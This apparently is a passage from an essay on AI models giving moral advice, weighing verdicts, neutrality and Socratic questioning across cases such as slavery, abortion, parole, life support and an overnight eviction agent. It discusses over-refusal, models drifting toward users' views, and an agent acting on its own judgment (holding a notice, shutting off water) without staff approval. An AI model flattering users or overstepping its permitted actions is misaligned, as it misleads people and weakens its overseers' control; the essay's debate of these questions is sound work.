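Satisfaction is a poor guide to how a model should behave, because Nahar's participants were happier with a false answer than with none. Training models on ratings like these would push them to give verdicts, good or bad. The studies do support the narrower claim that a model should rarely decline, and that when it does, it should give its reason and offer whatever help it can.

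Hedging may be more useful. Another study in the same review found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in a model's answer and less likely to rely on it. By contrast, people in the experiments by Landes and colleagues and Krügel and colleagues followed a bare recommendation about as readily as one with reasons. A plain statement of doubt might therefore do more than an argument to stop people from following a verdict automatically, although someone would have to test this on moral advice. Hedging would also help only if the model expressed doubt when its answer was doubtful, and *Crocodile Tears* gives some reason to worry that it wouldn't.

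### The case for competent answers

Lazar thinks that people who ask one of the best models about a personal dilemma will almost always get a more sensible answer than most humans would give them. If that is right, people lose good advice when a model withholds its answer. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise exists and that engineers can put it into a machine. Lazar's standard is less demanding because it only requires a verdict to be reasonable.

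The range of reasonable views is wide. Lazar says it includes that of a thoroughgoing libertarian who builds morality around selfish non-interference. An adviser with that view might tell a woman that she owes her lonely mother nothing, and still be within that range.

Lazar's better argument is that holding back also takes moral competence. One user may want help thinking, while another has thought about the problem for weeks and needs a straight answer. Lazar expects that models will have to judge when to support people's own decisions rather than make the decisions for them, and that most humans probably lack the skill to do this well. A rule against ever giving moral verdicts would remove the need for that judgment, but the model would then treat both users the same way.

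### An adviser that applies the user's values

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed a program that takes its values from the user. People often fall short of their own standards because they lack time or information. Someone who cares about animals, for instance, can't investigate where every restaurant gets its meat. The program would ask what matters to her, gather the facts, and rank the restaurants by how well they fit her answers. Someone who wanted to be a good Catholic but didn't know which principles applied could choose a version that Catholic experts had set up.

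The program advises the user that *if* these are her principles, she ought to go to this restaurant, so it doesn't need to settle whether eating meat is wrong. Giubilini and Savulescu reject moral relativism, but they think starting from people's own values respects their autonomy.

One problem is that some people have bad values. If you told the program that you cared only about money, it would tell you to sell the laptop online. Giubilini and Savulescu propose "moral filters" that would stop the program from recommending things like killing or stealing. They also hope that uncomfortable advice will make people think again. A utilitarian who hears that he should give away half his income might give a third instead, or decide that he isn't a utilitarian.

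Volkman and Gabriels think this kind of adviser faces a dilemma. If it only applies the values people already have, it can make them more consistent but not much better. If its designers steer it toward better values, people who don't share those values must either obey it or ignore it, and it becomes an oracle again. This dilemma seems overstated, because a friend can point out something you overlooked without flattering you or giving you orders, and a program could do the same. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* raises a harder problem. People's values change, and people often don't recognize their own values, so they can't simply give the program a list of them.

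### An adviser that asks questions

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) proposed an AI assistant that would help people reason without telling them what to conclude. It would ask relevant questions, provide information and point out flaws in the user's argument, without being committed to any ethical view, according to the summary in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*. Lara developed the proposal into a chatbot called SocrAI in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*.

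In the laptop case, the model might ask what you told your uncle, whether it would matter if he had turned down another computer, and whether he could fairly back out if he found a cheaper one. Answering these questions would use several of the abilities that Hills counts as moral understanding.

Volkman and Gabriels support the idea of an AI that asks Socratic questions, but they object to making it neutral. The real Socrates had a point of view, and they doubt that bland questioning can teach anyone much. They would prefer several AI mentors, each trained in a different tradition, so that a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius could argue with the user and with each other. The user would consult them like books in a library and stay in charge. Volkman and Gabriels accept that this might make moral questions harder, which they consider a philosopher's proper job. They admit that whether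 it would improve anyone's judgment is an empirical question.

Socratic questioning would suit a student with time to reflect better than someone waiting outside an intensive care unit. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compared several personas for moral assistants and found that the Socratic one reasoned well but responded poorly to emotion. It recommends using that persona when users ask to explore their values, and stopping the questions immediately if someone's safety is at risk.

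### What the choice should depend on

Each of these proposals suits some situations, and five features of a situation seem to matter most.

The first consideration is whether the output takes effect by itself. A system needs a stronger justification for acting on a moral judgment than for stating it, because people can ignore a bad verdict but not an eviction notice.

Authority and accountability also matter, but how much depends on the case. If you ask a model about the laptop and it gives you a verdict, you still make the decision, so your authority to decide is no reason for the model to withhold its verdict. But some people hold offices that require them to judge for themselves and answer for the result. A chatbot's verdict can undermine that, even if they remain free to reject it.

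It also matters who would bear the harm. People are entitled to take risks with their own interests. If the risk falls on someone else, that person usually isn't in the conversation, and most of the models that Tennant and colleagues tested drifted toward the user's view. The model should raise the absent person's interests even if nobody asks about them.

Another consideration is whether the answer is settled or reasonably contested. Almost every moral claim has had opponents, so disagreement alone doesn't make an answer reasonably contested. A better test is whether someone who knew the facts and gave everyone's interests some weight could hold the opposing view. If they could, a verdict from a widely used model would push many people toward the same answer on a question where they have good grounds to differ.

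Finally, a model can leave a decision to a person only if that person can be reached before the decision has to be made.

Refusal makes sense only in the few cases where discussing the question would itself help someone do serious wrong, such as when a man wants moral arguments to persuade his wife not to report his violence. Even then, the model should explain why it won't help. None of the six cases below calls for a refusal. The choice of response in each is based on argument, and experiments inform only some of the details.

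### Slavery, the laptop and abortion

If a student asks whether slavery was wrong, the model should say yes without hedging and explain that slavery treated people as property and that its defenders dismissed the claims of the people they enslaved. The test above settles the question, and answering it doesn't take a decision away from anyone. If the student asks how people defended slavery, the model can explain that as history.

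A balanced reply would be a serious mistake here, which shows a limit of the neutrality that Stray and colleagues propose. They define a neutral reply as one that gets as much approval as possible while keeping approval equal on the two sides. In a country whose voters were split over slavery, a reply that gave each side a paragraph might score well, especially if nobody surveyed the enslaved. Stray and colleagues intend their definition for controversial questions of value, but we can't use approval ratings to decide which controversies deserve neutrality. We can't use the law either. Volkman and Gabriels give the example of Rosa Parks, who broke the law in Alabama in 1955 by refusing to give up her bus seat to a white passenger.

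The model should also give a verdict on *The laptop*, but a less certain one. You made a promise, $100 is probably not enough to excuse breaking it, and your uncle would bear the loss. The model should recommend keeping the promise and mention what could change its answer, such as if you had told him only that you would think about it. It might ask about that first. It should avoid asking which option you prefer, since knowing that could sway its answer. It should also suggest calling your uncle, because only he can release you from the promise. Neither piece of advice in Landes and colleagues' experiments suggested this.

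If someone asks whether abortion is wrong, the model should lay out the main considerations and leave the judgment to them. Informed people who take everyone's interests seriously disagree about what a fetus is owed and what a woman may refuse to do with her body. The model should still correct factual errors on either side. Going by the approval ratings, most users will probably tolerate a balanced answer but some opponents of abortion will resent it, and their resentment isn't a good reason for the model to take either side.

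Two paragraphs on the public debate won't much help a pregnant woman who asks what *she* should do. The model can ask what worries her, give her accurate medical and legal information, and use the conditional form that Giubilini and Savulescu suggest. For example, it could say that if she believes a fetus has the same right to life as a child, some options will be hard for her to justify, and if she doesn't, other considerations will matter more. If she doesn't know what she believes, questions will help her more than conditionals. The model shouldn't press her toward its own verdict.

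### Parole, life support and an agent working alone

A parole officer asks a chatbot whether to report a parolee who has missed two appointments. A report could send him back to prison. The chatbot should go through the considerations, ask what might be missing from the file, and offer to look for weaknesses in the officer's reasoning. It should leave the decision to the officer and explain why.

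The main reason is that the man can't respond to an adviser he doesn't know about. Even under a law like Virginia's, which allows legal challenges to AI tools, he would have nothing to challenge if the advice came in a private chat. If the state adopted a tested tool and put its recommendations in the file, there would be less reason to withhold them. The experiments on bare recommendations are another reason for caution, since an officer who sees a verdict may follow it without weighing the reasons. The one exception is if the officer wants to report the man because of his race. Then the model should say plainly that this is wrong.

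Suppose a woman has to tell the doctors whether her unconscious brother would want to stay on life support. She has authority only because she speaks for him, so a Socratic adviser's usual questions about the user's own values would be a mistake. The model should ask what he said about illness, whether he left written instructions and what made his life worth living to him. It should also help her prepare questions for the doctors. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that an adviser could take the values of a user's partner into account when a choice affects the partner, but here the brother's values should come first.

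The model shouldn't recommend whether to withdraw treatment, because the answer depends mostly on a man described to it in only a few sentences. People also think less of such recommendations when they come from an AI, but this is a weaker reason because those people could be wrong.

But the model shouldn't use her authority as an excuse not to answer her. If she wants her brother kept alive, she might ask whether she would be betraying him by following his written wish to stop treatment. The model can tell her that she wouldn't be. A safety filter shouldn't prevent that answer either. Giubilini and Savulescu's program would not advise about killing, and a crude version of that rule could block a question like hers.

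In the last case, a property company uses an AI agent to send overdue-rent notices overnight. One file contains a message saying that the tenant is in the hospital. The notice would start an eviction, and nobody at the company is awake. Since the notice takes effect without further action and the tenant would bear the harm, the agent should hold it, send the others, and leave a message for the staff.

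A rough calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the person in charge would choose differently from the agent, *L* the loss if the agent acts and that person would have been right, and *w* the cost of waiting. The agent should wait if

*p* × *L* > *w*

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the staff would hold the notice, sending it wrongly would cost the tenant $5,000, and a day's delay costs the company $50. Waiting then avoids an expected loss of $1,000 for $50. Suppose instead that a pipe bursts and the agent can shut off the building's water. Waiting until morning could do $10,000 of damage, while a mistaken shutoff would inconvenience some tenants until somebody turned the water back on. The agent should shut off the water and report what it did. The numbers will usually be guesses, and the formula leaves out any right people have to make the decision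 themselves. But it explains why an agent needs less permission for actions that are easy to undo.

Lazar argues that agents will face too many kinds of situations for developers to write a rule for each, and that having humans review every choice would lose the benefits of using agents. Snoswell and colleagues agree that agents will have to reason about ethics on the spot unless developers confine them tightly enough to resolve every conflict in advance.

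However, Snoswell and colleagues also say that models understand morality far better than they act on it. A model that gives an excellent answer about the tenant in a chat might still send the eviction notice when it is working through a thousand files. Until developers can show that agents act on what they understand, they have good reason to limit what agents can do unsupervised. For example, an agent that can only draft eviction notices doesn't have to decide whether to send one.

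### Objections

Deciding which questions count as contested is itself a moral judgment, and a company might call a question contested just to avoid customer complaints. The company can't draw this line neutrally, but giving verdicts on every question would require it to make even more moral judgments. It can at least publish how it draws the line so outsiders can object. A balanced reply can also mislead by making a weak argument look as good as a strong one. Some of Stray's participants complained about this, including one who insisted that there were not two sides to school vouchers. Even on a contested question, a model can point out that a particular argument is bad.

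A list of considerations can steer people too. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) found that people who interacted with a chatbot built to favor rule-based judgments became more inclined toward such judgments. This shift was linked to more negative views of every proposed policy in the study, though the link comes from mediation analysis and may not be causal. In the experiment by Venerina and colleagues, one participant who heard an AI's reasons said it had led them to think about the case "as if it were murder". An adviser can have that effect without stating a verdict, which makes the influence harder to notice. Volkman and Gabriels's disagreeing mentors are one remedy. A simpler one is for the model to add what someone on the other side would say is missing from its list.

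Models can sometimes give verdicts even if people follow them whatever the reasons. A user who follows good advice to keep a promise does the right thing, even if they understand it less well than they might. Following a verdict is most dangerous when it could easily be wrong, or when someone else is relying on the user's own judgment, as the man on parole is. The model should hold back in those cases. In the laptop case, people's readiness to follow is mostly a reason to make sure the advice is good.

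A model that keeps deferring, on the other hand, may leave people without help. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* argues that people with a moral problem often want closeness more than instruction, and recommends asking a friend as well. That is sensible for people who have a friend to ask, but some turn to a chatbot because they can't reach or afford anyone else, and the woman at the hospital may have to answer the doctors at two in the morning. The model should give her something she can use, even if it is only the right question to ask them.
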